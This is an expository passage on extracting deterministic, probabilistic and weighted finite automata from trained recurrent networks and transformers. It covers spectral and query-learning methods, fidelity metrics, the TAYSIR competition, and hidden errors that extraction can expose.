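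An individual network's weights can sometimes be used to prove that it agrees with a DFA on strings of every length. The toy network in the running example meets Forcada's conditions, which proves that it always agrees with the three-state DFA. Testing any finite number of random strings could not prove this. The proof is much harder for a trained network with hundreds of hidden units, because one has to find suitable regions and then prove that the conditions hold at every point in them.

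## How are machines with probabilities extracted from language models?

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, whereas a DFA only accepts or rejects a string. A threshold can convert the probabilities into accept-or-reject decisions, but this discards most of the information. Suppose two networks have learned the running example, the strings without adjacent zeros. After a 1, one network gives the symbol 0 a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, both yield the same three-state DFA, although the first network generates strings with far more zeros.

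Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, add that people rarely train recurrent networks to accept or reject strings. They therefore think that extracting a DFA shows what recurrent networks can learn, but does not interpret the ones already in use. Interpreting those requires a machine that outputs numbers.

### Probabilities in states or numbers in matrices

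A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA, moves between states like a DFA, but each state q has a probability p(q, σ) for every next symbol σ and for the end of the string. These probabilities add up to 1. If q₀ is the start state and qᵢ the state after i symbols, the PDFA gives a string the probability

P(w₁…wₙ) = p(q₀, w₁) · p(q₁, w₂) · … · p(qₙ₋₁, wₙ) · p(qₙ, end).

A PDFA for the running example needs only the states A and B. Suppose that in A, 0 and 1 each have probability 0.4 and ending the string has probability 0.2, while in B, 1 has probability 0.8 and ending the string has probability 0.2. The string 01 then has probability 0.4 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.064. The PDFA needs no dead state because 0 has probability zero in B.

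A weighted finite automaton, or WFA, is not in one state at a time. It carries a vector with one number per state and multiplies it by a matrix at every symbol:

f(w₁…wₙ) = αᵀ M(w₁) M(w₂) … M(wₙ) β.

Here α is the start vector, β the end vector, and M(σ) the matrix for the symbol σ. The entries can be any real numbers, and f can be something other than a probability, such as the strength of a sentiment.

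Every PDFA is a WFA with the same number of states. Row q of M(σ) contains p(q, σ) in the column of the next state and zeros elsewhere. But some WFAs have no equivalent PDFA. Suppose a generator picks one of two biased coins at random and keeps using it, stopping with probability 0.1 before each toss. One coin gives a 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A WFA with one state per coin computes the probability of every string. A PDFA would need infinitely many states, because each 1 makes it more likely that the generator picked the first coin. In a run of ones, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 starts at 0.45, rises to 0.612 after one 1 and 0.688 after two, and keeps rising with each further 1.

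### From a table of outputs to matrices

Spectral extraction uses linear algebra to compute a weighted finite automaton (WFA) from the network's outputs. It starts from the Hankel matrix of the function f that the network computes. This matrix has a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and the entry H[u, v] = f(uv). It is laid out like the observation table of L*, but its entries are numbers instead of accept/reject labels.

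L* creates one state per distinct row, but a WFA needs only one per linearly independent row, meaning a row that is not a weighted sum of the others. The number of such rows is the rank of the matrix. Ayache and colleagues recount a theorem from the early 1970s that some WFA computes f if and only if the full Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and that the smallest such WFA has as many states as the rank. If f is 1 for the strings in the running example and 0 for all others, the matrix has three distinct rows, but the row for the dead state contains only zeros. The rank is therefore 2, one less than the number of states in the minimal DFA.

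The full matrix is infinite, so extraction uses a finite block of it:

1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes.
2. Query the network to fill H[u, v] = f(uv) and, for every symbol σ, a second matrix H(σ)[u, v] = f(uσv).
3. Factor H into a product PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows. The number r becomes the number of states.
4. Compute M(σ) = P⁺ H(σ) S⁺. The start vector is the row of H for the empty prefix times S⁺, and the end vector is P⁺ times the column for the empty suffix.

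Here ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the matrix is invertible. The formula works because each row of P is the WFA's state vector after a prefix, and each column of S maps that vector to the weight of the whole string for a given suffix. Inserting σ between the prefix and suffix gives H(σ) = P M(σ) S, and multiplying by P⁺ on the left and S⁺ on the right isolates M(σ).

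Take the function that counts the letter a, with the empty string and a as both prefixes and suffixes. The counts for the empty string, a and aa are 0, 1 and 2, so

H = [[0, 1], [1, 2]] and H(a) = [[1, 2], [2, 3]].

Neither row of H is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. The simplest factorisation takes P = H and the identity matrix for S. The inverse of H is [[−2, 1], [1, 0]], which gives

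M(a) = [[0, −1], [1, 2]], α = (0, 1), β = (1, 0).

On the string aa, the vector goes from (0, 1) to (1, 2) and then to (2, 3). Multiplying by β picks out the first entry, 2, which is the number of a's. After n a's, the vector is (n, n + 1), the current count and the count after one more a. Inserting any other letter b doesn't change the count, so H(b) equals H and M(b) is the identity matrix. No Moore machine computes this function, because a machine with finitely many states has only finitely many outputs, and the count has no upper limit.

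The numbers from a trained network are never this exact, and small errors usually make all the rows of H linearly independent. Spectral extraction therefore factors H by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, and keeps only the r largest. A WFA for probabilities also has to predict next symbols. If M is the sum of the symbol matrices, the total probability of strings that begin with w is αᵀ M(w) (I − M)⁻¹ β. Dividing this total for wσ by the total for w gives the probability of σ after w.

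### Spectral extraction in practice

Ayache and colleagues drew random strings, took all their prefixes and suffixes, and filled the matrices from the networks' outputs. This required neither the networks' hidden states nor their training data. With 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and an alphabet of four symbols, the matrices have 3.2 million entries in total, though many refer to the same string.

They trained GRU networks on 48 problems from PAutomaC, a competition on learning probabilistic machines, with alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols and target machines of 6 to 73 states. They compared each WFA with its network using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the test strings more probability. The network's perplexity divided by the WFA's was close to 1 on all but two problems, where it was 0.37 and 0.75. It was also close to 1 for some networks that had learned their target badly, so the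 WFAs were not simply recovering the targets. The WFAs often needed few states. For example, an 11-state WFA matched the perplexity of a network trained on a 69-state machine. These results are somewhat optimistic, because they are the best over many ranks and table sizes and were chosen using the test strings.

The extracted WFAs also gave many strings negative values, which cannot be probabilities. Ayache and colleagues attribute this to tables that are too small, functions of infinite rank and noise in the entries. They treat negative values as zero probabilities, but replace them with 10⁻³⁰ so that they can take logarithms. In a test on sensor data from trucks, more than 40% of the strings received negative values at high ranks, yet the perplexity stayed close to the best possible. They conclude that the network also assigns those strings extremely low probabilities.

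That defence is fair if only likely strings matter, because the perplexity measure weights each string by its probability, so errors on rare strings barely affect it. On one PAutomaC problem, the WFA with the best perplexity ratio, 0.999, gave negative values to 41% of the test strings, and the best WFA for ranking the likely next symbols scored only 0.57 out of 1.

WFAs are also hard to read. A minimal DFA is unique up to the names of its states, but a minimal WFA can take infinitely many forms. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] with start vector (1, 0) and end vector (0, 1) also counts a's, but unlike the machine above, it has no negative entries. A single entry of an extracted matrix therefore has no fixed meaning. Ayache and colleagues acknowledge that readability declines as the number of states grows, and suggest choosing a small rank when readability matters more than accuracy.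 One of their five-state WFAs still had a perplexity ratio of 0.998.

### A WFA is a recurrent network without the squashing

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that weighted finite automata (WFAs) and second-order recurrent networks with linear activation can compute exactly the same functions on strings of symbols. A WFA with n states corresponds to a network with n hidden units.

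The proof is short. A second-order network with one input unit per symbol has a separate weight matrix for each symbol. With linear activation, the new hidden state is the symbol's matrix times the old state, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden values. This is the formula of a WFA, except that the state is a column vector instead of a row vector.

Spectral extraction replaces a nonlinear network with a linear one, which may need more states even when an exact WFA exists. Li, Rabusseau and Precup (2017), in *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata*, point out that squaring the output of a k-state WFA can require up to k² states. For example, a WFA needs three states to compute the square of the number of a's in a string, but a nonlinear machine could compute the count with two and square it at the end.

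The equivalence can also be used in the other direction, to train networks. Rabusseau and colleagues derive the first provably correct learning algorithm for linear second-order networks, including those that read continuous vectors. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, show that Hankel matrices of WFAs have a further regularity. If the matrices are stored in a compressed format that exploits it, the spectral algorithm takes exponentially less time relative to their size.

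### Learning a PDFA with a tolerance

Query learning can produce a PDFA instead, which never outputs a negative value and is in only one state at a time. If the teacher is exact, L* needs few changes. In *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024), a membership query returns a string's weight, and the algorithm returns an automaton that matches the target exactly. A trained network can give a slightly different distribution after every prefix, so an exact learner would keep adding states forever.

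Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, treat two rows of the table as equal if no two corresponding entries differ by more than a tolerance t. Each entry is the probability of a string's last symbol, given everything before it. Probabilities of whole strings would not work, because they are close to zero for all long strings and every row would look the same.

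This kind of equality is not transitive. Suppose t is 0.1 and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.40 after the prefix u, 0.48 after v and 0.56 after w. Then v can share a state with u or with w, but u and w cannot share one. L* never faces this choice, because exact equality sorts the rows into groups by itself. Weiss and colleagues form the groups in four steps:

1. Group the prefixes roughly, by which rows are equal within t.
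2. Split any group from which one symbol leads to several groups.
3. Split groups further until every two prefixes in a group are equal within t.
4. Repeat the second step, because the third can leave one symbol leading to several groups again.

Each group becomes a state whose distribution is the average of its members' distributions, weighted by how likely each prefix is. Since v could have joined either group, two states of the PDFA may contain prefixes that no suffix in the table separates. L* guarantees a separating suffix for every pair of states, but the tolerance removes this guarantee. Kolen's objection also partly applies again, because the states now depend partly on the choice of t and on the grouping procedure. Rounding all probabilities to fixed intervals would restore transitivity, but it would separate 0.099 from 0.101 if an interval boundary fell between them.

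The algorithm can stop at any time, and the PDFA's next-symbol probabilities are then within t of the network's for every prefix in the table. For other prefixes, the PDFA's accuracy depends on a search for counterexamples, which sampled 500 strings in the experiments. Small errors at each step can also compound. If the network gives each symbol in a 20-symbol string a probability of 0.5 and the PDFA gives each 0.6, their probabilities for the whole string differ by a factor of 38.

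For some models, no PDFA meets the tolerance everywhere. A PDFA for the generator with two coins would have to reach the same state after n ones and after m ones, for some n and some m ≥ n + 2. After n further zeros, the true probability of a 1 is 0.45 in the first case and at least 0.688 in the second, and no single number is within 0.1 of both. Long runs of this kind are rare, so random sampling could easily miss the error.

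Weiss and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs trained on ten problems from SPiCe, a competition in next-symbol prediction, and on three small PDFAs whose state depends on the entire string. They compared it with spectral extraction and with n-grams, which predict from only the last few symbols (at most five here). The percentages give the share of positions where the machine's most likely next symbol differed from the network's:

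| Network trained on | PDFA | Spectral WFA | n-gram | States in the PDFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 4,988 |
| SPiCe 1 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% | 152 |
| SPiCe 2 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 962 |
| SPiCe 3 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% | 675 |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs) | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 4,999 |
| SPiCe 6 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% | 5,000 |
| SPiCe 7 | 62.6% | 80.1% | 44.1% | 4,996 |
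| SPiCe 9 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 4,992 |
| SPiCe 10 | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 4,987 |
| SPiCe 14 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% | 4,999 |
| a cycle of nine states | 0% | 0% | 12.9% | 9 |
| a cycle of five states | 0% | 0.2% | 12.0% | 5 |
| Tomita 5 with probabilities | 0% | 0% | 18.9% | 4 |

The PDFA beat the spectral WFA on eight of the ten SPiCe problems. On the three small machines, it recovered the target's exact structure, whereas the best spectral WFAs had between 44 and 80 states. Every PDFA is a WFA of the same size, so a nine-state WFA would have been enough for the largest target. The extra states probably fit the network's small deviations from the target.

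On six SPiCe problems, including the English verbs, the n-gram did much better than either of the other models. It was trained on five million strings sampled from the network, which helped, and the next symbol in such data depends mostly on the last few symbols. The PDFAs for these problems had about 5,000 states, the limit Weiss and colleagues set, and none had passed the equivalence check. So the method reliably finds small probabilistic machines when the network has learned one, but it gave neither an accurate nor a readable description of the networks trained on real-world data.

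If the tolerance t is too large, the algorithm can stop too early. For SPiCe 1, t = 0.1 produced a single-state PDFA that passed the check but disagreed with the network 37.6% of the time. Lowering t to 0.05 and dropping the filters for unlikely prefixes and suffixes produced the 152-state PDFA in the table. Weiss and colleagues recommend starting with a large t and reducing it if the algorithm finishes suspiciously early. Because the algorithm uses only next-symbol probabilities, it also works on transformers such as GPT-2.

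### Finding counterexamples by regression

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) applies query learning to WFAs. Its table is closed when the row of every extended prefix is a weighted sum of existing rows. A singular value decomposition again discards small deviations.

Okudono and colleagues' main contribution is the search for counterexamples. When Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs in 2018, they assigned each region of hidden states to one state of the DFA. A WFA carries a vector instead, so Okudono and colleagues use regression to predict that vector from the network's hidden state, training it on the strings tried so far. The prediction shows which parts of the WFA's vector space the search has already covered. The search first extends strings far from those parts, and it abandons a string once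 more than M earlier ones lie close to it. A string counts as a counterexample if the network's output and the WFA's output differ by at least 0.05.

They tested this on LSTMs trained to imitate random WFAs with outputs between 0 and 1. They compared it with a search that tries strings in order of length and uses the same WFA learner, not with spectral extraction from a fixed table. When training strings were drawn uniformly, regression had no advantage. At M = 5, its mean squared error was 0.00044 after about 6,400 seconds on average, and the plain search reached 0.00042 in about the same time. In a second test, the training strings never returned to a letter once they had left it, so aabccc could occur but aaba could not. Regression with M = 2 was the most accurate overall in this test, probably because the plain search spends its time on strings such as aaba, for which the network's outputs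 mean little because it was not trained on such strings.

The extracted WFAs computed their outputs about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though the networks ran on a graphics processor. Speed may be a better reason than readability to extract a WFA. The WFAs typically had a few times as many states as the machines the networks had learned to imitate.

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose combining the two approaches, but they have not yet tested the idea. They would use a partition of the hidden states to find counterexamples, then enlarge the Hankel matrix with the prefixes and suffixes of those counterexamples for the next spectral extraction.

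### Text classifiers

Query learning becomes too slow when the alphabet is the vocabulary of a natural language, so methods for text return to grouping. One is decision-guided extraction, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2021. Wickramasinghe and colleagues say it uses the network's prediction after each word, along with the context, to guide how it builds the WFA.

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) introduced a related method in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The method runs a classifier on its training texts and records the classifier's label probabilities after every word. It then groups these outputs into states with k-means, using 40 states for one dataset and 20 for another. The matrix for each word records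 how often the word led from each state to each other state. The end vector contains the average label probabilities of each state.

Most words are too rare to fill their matrices this way. One dataset of news headlines has 20,317 different words but only about 206,000 words in total, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of the vocabulary occurs no more than twice. A word seen twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its matrix. Wei and colleagues fill an empty row partly from the word's other rows, giving more weight to states with similar label probabilities, and partly with a chance of staying in the same state, since many words do not change the classification.

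A second problem is that the states record only the current prediction. A sentiment classifier may output similar probabilities after "the film was" and "the film was not", but "good" should have opposite effects in the two cases. If both prefixes share a state, the matrix for "good" averages the two effects. Wei and colleagues counter the loss of context by mixing every matrix with the identity matrix, which makes the WFA retain earlier evidence for longer. This may help in general, but it cannot separate these two prefixes. To observe more transitions, they also replace some words with synonyms or an unknown-word marker and run the network on the altered sentences.

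The table shows how often the WFA and the network chose the same label for a test text:

| Method | News headlines, seven topics | Wikipedia comments, toxic or not |
|---|---|---|
| empty rows left at zero | 26% | 57% |
| empty rows filled uniformly | 60% | 86% |
| empty rows filled from other states | 80% | 91% |
| also mixed with the identity matrix | 82% | 92% |
| also with altered sentences | 84% | 94% |

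Filling the empty rows accounts for most of the improvement. The final figures are less impressive next to the networks' own accuracy. The networks classified 81% of the headlines and 90% of the comments correctly, so the correct labels agree with them only three and four points less than the WFAs do. These figures alone don't show how many of the networks' mistakes the WFAs reproduce.

With 40 states, each word has a matrix of 1,600 numbers, and the whole vocabulary has about 32 million, too many to read as a diagram. But unlike the entries produced by spectral extraction, these are not arbitrary, because each state represents a set of average label probabilities. Wei and colleagues use these probabilities to explain single words. Each transition shifts the label probabilities from those of one state to those of another, and combining the shifts with the transition probabilities shows how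 a word tends to move the classifier's prediction. Two words with similar matrices have similar effects on the classifier even if their meanings differ.

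## How is the quality of an extracted automaton measured?

Researchers measure the quality of an extracted automaton in several ways, and two measures can rank the same automata in opposite orders. An agreement figure, such as those Wei and colleagues report for text classifiers, means little unless the reader knows which test texts they used and how a trivial automaton would score on them.

### Agreement and the choice of test strings

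The usual measure for acceptors is the agreement rate. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) defines it for a test set X as

fidelity = 1 − |F △ R| / |X|,

where F contains the test strings that the network accepts, R those that the machine accepts, and F △ R those that only one of them accepts. Every string counts equally, so the result depends heavily on which strings are in X.

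Suppose a network has learned the running example perfectly, and two extraction methods return wrong machines. One machine rejects everything. The other forbids three adjacent zeros instead of two, so it accepts every legal string and some illegal ones. On strings of 30 symbols, they agree with the network this often:

| Test strings | Machine that rejects everything | Machine that forbids only three zeros |
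|---|---|---|
| uniformly random | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| half legal, half random illegal strings | 50% | 95.5% |
| legal strings with one zero doubled | 100% | 0% |

Only about one random string in 500 is legal, so the useless machine, which rejects every string, ranks first on a uniform sample. A balanced sample reverses the ranking, and a sample of near misses reverses it again. It helps to report agreement separately for the strings the network accepts and those it rejects, because the useless machine then scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

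A poor automaton can score well on uniformly sampled strings. When Weiss and colleagues applied k-means to an LSTM trained on email addresses, the extracted automaton rejected every string, even with up to 100 clusters. It would probably score near 100% on a uniform sample, because the sample would contain almost no email addresses. For such languages, they built their test sets from valid strings and slightly altered copies of them.

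An extracted automaton's agreement with its network can also depend on the length of the test strings. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), which compares network architectures, found a similar effect in how accurately networks recognize their target languages. One transformer classified 99.5% of short test strings correctly but only 59.6% of long ones, while another scored 96.7% on short strings and 80.4% on long ones.

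An incomplete automaton, such as those Weiss and colleagues extracted with the equal-interval grid, also needs a coverage figure, which is the share of strings it can read to the end. For one group of three GRUs, agreement on readable strings of length 50 was 96%, but coverage was only 2.7%.

Another measure is the average length up to the first error,

(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N,

where tᵢ is the length of the shortest prefix of the i-th test string on which the machine and the network disagree. If they disagree independently at 1% of positions, the average on very long strings is 100 symbols. A machine that is right for the first 990 symbols of a 1,000-symbol string and wrong for the last ten also errs at 1% of positions, but its first error comes at symbol 991. This measure can therefore distinguish a machine that errs throughout from one that misses slow drift in the hidden states. It ignores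 everything after the first error, and strings without any error need a separate count.

### Comparing predictions

For next-symbol predictors, the word error rate is the share of positions at which the machine's most likely next symbol differs from the network's. It counts a swap between two almost equally likely symbols as a full error. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is more lenient. Let a₁, …, a_k be the machine's k most likely symbols in order, b₁, …, b_k the network's, and P the network's probability. Then

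NDCG_k = Σ P(aₙ)/log₂(n + 1) ÷ Σ P(bₙ)/log₂(n + 1),

with both sums running from n = 1 to k. If the network gives three symbols the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the machine swaps the first two, NDCG₂ is 0.89. A perfect score is 1.

Word error rate and NDCG can rank the same machines differently. For one network trained on data from the SPiCe competition, the PDFA that Weiss and colleagues extracted had a better word error rate than an n-gram but a worse NDCG, 0.987 against 0.991. On their probabilistic version of Tomita 5, the n-gram had a word error rate of 18.9% but still had an NDCG of 0.991.

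Neither measure checks the values of the machine's probabilities. If the network gives two symbols probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the machine gives them 0.99 and 0.01, both scores are perfect. Perplexity would show the difference, but Weiss and colleagues could not use it because spectral WFAs do not always output probabilities.

The choice of test strings matters here too. Ayache and colleagues evaluated their WFAs on the competition's test strings and on strings sampled from the network, using both perplexity and NDCG. The best rank and table size generally differed among the four combinations of test set and metric.

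### Size and time

Marzouk argues that a fair comparison of extraction methods must account for the number of states, because larger automata can be expected to succeed more often. But state counts are comparable only between machines of the same kind. With five states and four symbols, a DFA has 20 transitions and a WFA has 100 matrix entries. A small state count is also not an advantage if reproducing the network's behaviour requires more states.

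Extraction time depends on the hardware and on when the method stops. Weiss and colleagues measure from the start of extraction until a DFA is returned, including the time spent training the classifiers that split regions. Extraction can also be short because the equivalence check wrongly accepts a DFA. The group of LSTMs that included the false two-state DFA took 2.9 seconds on average, the same as a group in which every extraction succeeded.

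### The TAYSIR competition

Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues ran a contest in spring 2023 to compare extraction methods on the same networks (*TAYSIR Competition*, 2023). One track had 11 acceptors and the other had 10 language models, all chosen from more than 10,000 trained networks. Each track included one transformer, and the rest were simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. The training data ranged from artificial languages to protein sequences, English and software. Teams received the networks and some validation strings, but not the test strings. Seven teams submitted more than 700 machines.

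The score, where lower is better, combined closeness to the network with computing cost:

score = ½ · C · error + ¼ · (memory ratio) + ¼ · (time ratio).

The ratios are the machine's memory use and running time divided by the network's. For acceptors, the error is the share of strings that the two classify differently, and C is 1. For language models, the error is the mean squared difference between the probabilities they assign to whole strings, and C is one million.

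The resource-use terms did not measure readability. A DFA with 1,000 states over ten symbols takes 37 kilobytes, while the software that every entry had to use took about 120 megabytes. On six acceptors, the leading machines made almost no errors, so the ranking depended on memory use. On one of them, a machine with a tiny error rate beat two that made no errors because it used 89 megabytes and they used about 120.

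Muškardin and colleagues won overall by combining query learning with conformance testing. They used L* and an algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani that needs about one round per state, which makes it easy to stop early when a network's language is not regular. For the language models, they sorted the outputs on the validation strings, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals, and learned a Moore machine with the intervals as labels. They used each interval's mean as the prediction. This method placed first on nine of the ten language models.

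Their results also show that a perfect test score guarantees little. For one acceptor, they extracted an eight-state DFA with 100% agreement, but stronger testing led to a ten-state DFA. Two minimal DFAs of different sizes always disagree on some string, so the test set had missed at least one disagreement. For another acceptor, an 18-state DFA had an error rate of 0.002%, yet a stronger search found many counterexamples.

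*Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) reports that the toolbox, which came second, replaced equivalence queries with random strings, as in PAC learning. For one acceptor trained on a context-free language, it took 18 hours to extract a DFA with about 33,700 states, which disagreed with the network on 3.1% of test strings. On the same network, the winners stopped after 200 rounds, which gives a DFA of about 200 states, and their error rate was 0.7%.

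All the competition entries did badly on a GRU trained to separate enzymes from other proteins. The best entry classified 32.7% of test strings differently from the GRU, only 0.02 percentage points less than an automaton that rejects every string. Mayr and colleagues could find nothing better than that automaton. The winners reproduced an LSTM trained on the same proteins with an error rate of 0.8%, so the data alone don't explain the difficulty.

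It was also difficult to extract a DFA from a simple recurrent network trained on a regular language. The winners' DFA had 7,708 states and disagreed with the network on 7.5% of test strings. The network had classified 99.8% of its own test strings correctly, so if the competition's test strings were similar, a DFA for the target language would have disagreed with it on only about 0.2% of them. In that case, a much better DFA existed, but no team found it.

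The language-model track used a weaker measure, the squared difference between the network's and the automaton's probabilities. A long string has a probability close to zero under almost any model, so even a large relative error barely affects this measure. Mayr and colleagues got a perfect score of zero with a five-state PDFA for a network trained on the SPiCe 10 protein data. Weiss and colleagues had extracted a much larger PDFA from their own SPiCe 10 network, and it did badly on word error rate. The networks differed, but the difference in measures probably explains more of the contrast.

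The TAYSIR competition's website, *Transformers+RNN* (2023), offers the networks, datasets and evaluation scripts as a benchmark, along with extra transformers. The two 2026 extraction studies, by Ginn and colleagues and by Bhattamishra and colleagues, report results on other models, so their scores are not directly comparable with the competition's.

### Testing a network against a known automaton

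One can also test, without extracting a machine, whether a network respects the states of a known DFA. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose two such tests, based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests count a continuation as possible after a prefix if the model gives each symbol in the continuation a probability above a threshold ε.

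The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same DFA state, such as 1 and 0101 in the running example. The model should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations that the model allows after the first prefix. The pair fails if the model forbids any of them after the second. Compression precision is the average share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states. Let D be the set of continuations that the DFA allows after the first prefix but not the second, and B the set of those in D that stop at the first symbol where the two prefixes differ. For the prefixes 1 and 10, B contains only the string 0. Let Dₘ and Bₘ be the same sets for the model. Then

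recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|,  precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|.

The usual alternative checks only whether the model's next symbol is legal. Vafa and colleagues show the weakness of this test with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping disks until all seven columns are full. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, but its distinction recall is zero.

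In their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, where a state is the current intersection together with the destination. They also tested two existing transformers that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello:

| Model trained on | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
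| shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| synthetic Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three navigation models picked a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The differences in the table showed up when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. That model was also larger and was trained on about 30 times as many routes, so the kind of route may not be the only reason it did better.

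The compression test is so strict that, at ε = 0.01, a pair can fail because a single symbol has a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other. Lowering ε to one in a million raised the random-route model's compression precision to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11. None of the thresholds tried gave high scores on both tests.

These tests compare a network with its target, but their definitions work with any DFA. Replacing the target with an extracted DFA would test the DFA's fidelity to the network at the points where its states should differ.

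### Behaviour and inner computation

Agreement on every string would establish which prefixes the network treats as equivalent, but not how it does so. The toy network in the running example stores extra information in z, but a network that stored only which of the three states it is in would agree with the DFA equally well. In the TAYSIR competition, a two-state DFA matched the transformer acceptor on every test string, although a transformer has no recurrent state.

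Being able to read a state from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses that state. Vafa and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the current intersection from the random-route model's activations, and it was right 99% of the time. Yet for half of the tested states, the model allowed different continuations after two prefixes that led to the same state. To establish that a network uses the state it encodes, researchers must change its activations and measure the effect on its output.

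## What happens when the network has learned the language only approximately?

A network can pass its test set and still misclassify longer or rarer strings. Suppose a network has learned the running example, the language of strings without adjacent zeros, except that it also accepts two adjacent zeros if at least ten ones come directly before them. It accepts 111111111100 but still rejects every string with three zeros in a row.

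The shortest string the network gets wrong has twelve symbols, so it is right on all 4,095 strings of up to eleven symbols. It gets 15 of the 32,768 strings of 15 symbols wrong. Longer random strings are even less likely to expose the flaw, because nearly all of them also contain adjacent zeros, so the network correctly rejects them. At 100 symbols, only about one random string in six billion exposes the flaw, yet about 18% of the 100-symbol strings that the network accepts are illegal.

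### The states that one error adds

A DFA that reproduces this network exactly has to count ones, up to ten:

| State | Situation | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 (start) | nothing read yet, or one zero after ten or more ones | B | C1 | yes |
| C1 to C9 | a run of one to nine ones | B | the next C state | yes |
| C10 | a run of ten or more ones | C0 | C10 | yes |
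| B | last symbol a zero, and a further zero is not allowed | dead | C1 | yes |
| dead | forbidden zeros have occurred | dead | dead | no |

This machine has 13 states instead of three, and no smaller DFA matches the network. For example, the network accepts the continuation 1100 after a run of eight ones but not after a run of seven, so the two runs must lead to different states. If the flaw appeared after 100 ones instead of ten, the machine would need 103 states.

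Errors without a pattern can add even more states. If the network wrongly rejects a single legal string of 30 symbols, an exact DFA needs 31 extra states to recognise that string, one for each of its prefixes, including the empty one.

L* treats the network's answers as correct, so it builds the 13-state machine if its search for counterexamples finds the string 111111111100. That string alone is enough to produce all ten new states.

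Clustering with a coarse partition would probably return the three-state target instead. Suppose one group contains the hidden states of all legal prefixes that end in a zero. In random strings that are legal so far, about one such zero in 76 follows ten or more ones. A further zero therefore leads to rejection about 75 times as often as to acceptance, and a majority vote removes the rarer transition. A finer partition could preserve it, but only if the network's hidden states clearly separate long runs of ones from short ones.

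A weighted finite automaton that keeps the transition frequencies, as Wei and colleagues' method for text classifiers does, would average the two cases and give every second zero a weight of about 0.013 towards acceptance, regardless of how many ones came before. This weight is nearly right after a short run of ones but badly wrong after a long run. Spectral extraction would need rank 12 to reproduce the network exactly, compared with rank 2 for the target language. The flaw affects few entries of the Hankel matrix, so keeping only the two largest components would mostly remove it.

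### Errors that the test sets missed

Weiss and colleagues found hidden errors of this kind in networks that had classified all their training and test strings correctly. Each of the three networks below had 20,000 or 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, and each extraction had 400 seconds:

| Network | Target language | A string it wrongly accepts | Time to find it | States in the last DFA |
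|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | simple email addresses | 25.net | 1.6 seconds | 134 |
| LSTM | the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | aca11 | 85.4 seconds | 118 |
| GRU | simple lists in the JSON data format | two opening brackets, a comma, a closing bracket | 7.1 seconds | 441 |

These strings have only four to six symbols, and the errors are clear. The supposed email address has no @ sign, and aca11 lacks four of the five required digits. A GRU trained on balanced parentheses also accepted an unbalanced string of fewer than 20 symbols, although it had correctly classified its entire training set of more than 44,000 strings.

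Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" but don't report what share of their networks had them.

The digit network shows how easily extraction can miss an error. L* proposed the correct seven-state DFA for the target after 9.5 seconds, and a method that stopped there would have reported a perfect result. The search took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample aca11, and L* then built the 118-state DFA. That DFA agreed with the network on every training string, but so did the seven-state one, because the network had made no mistakes on those strings. The training strings therefore could not be used to tell which DFA described the network better.

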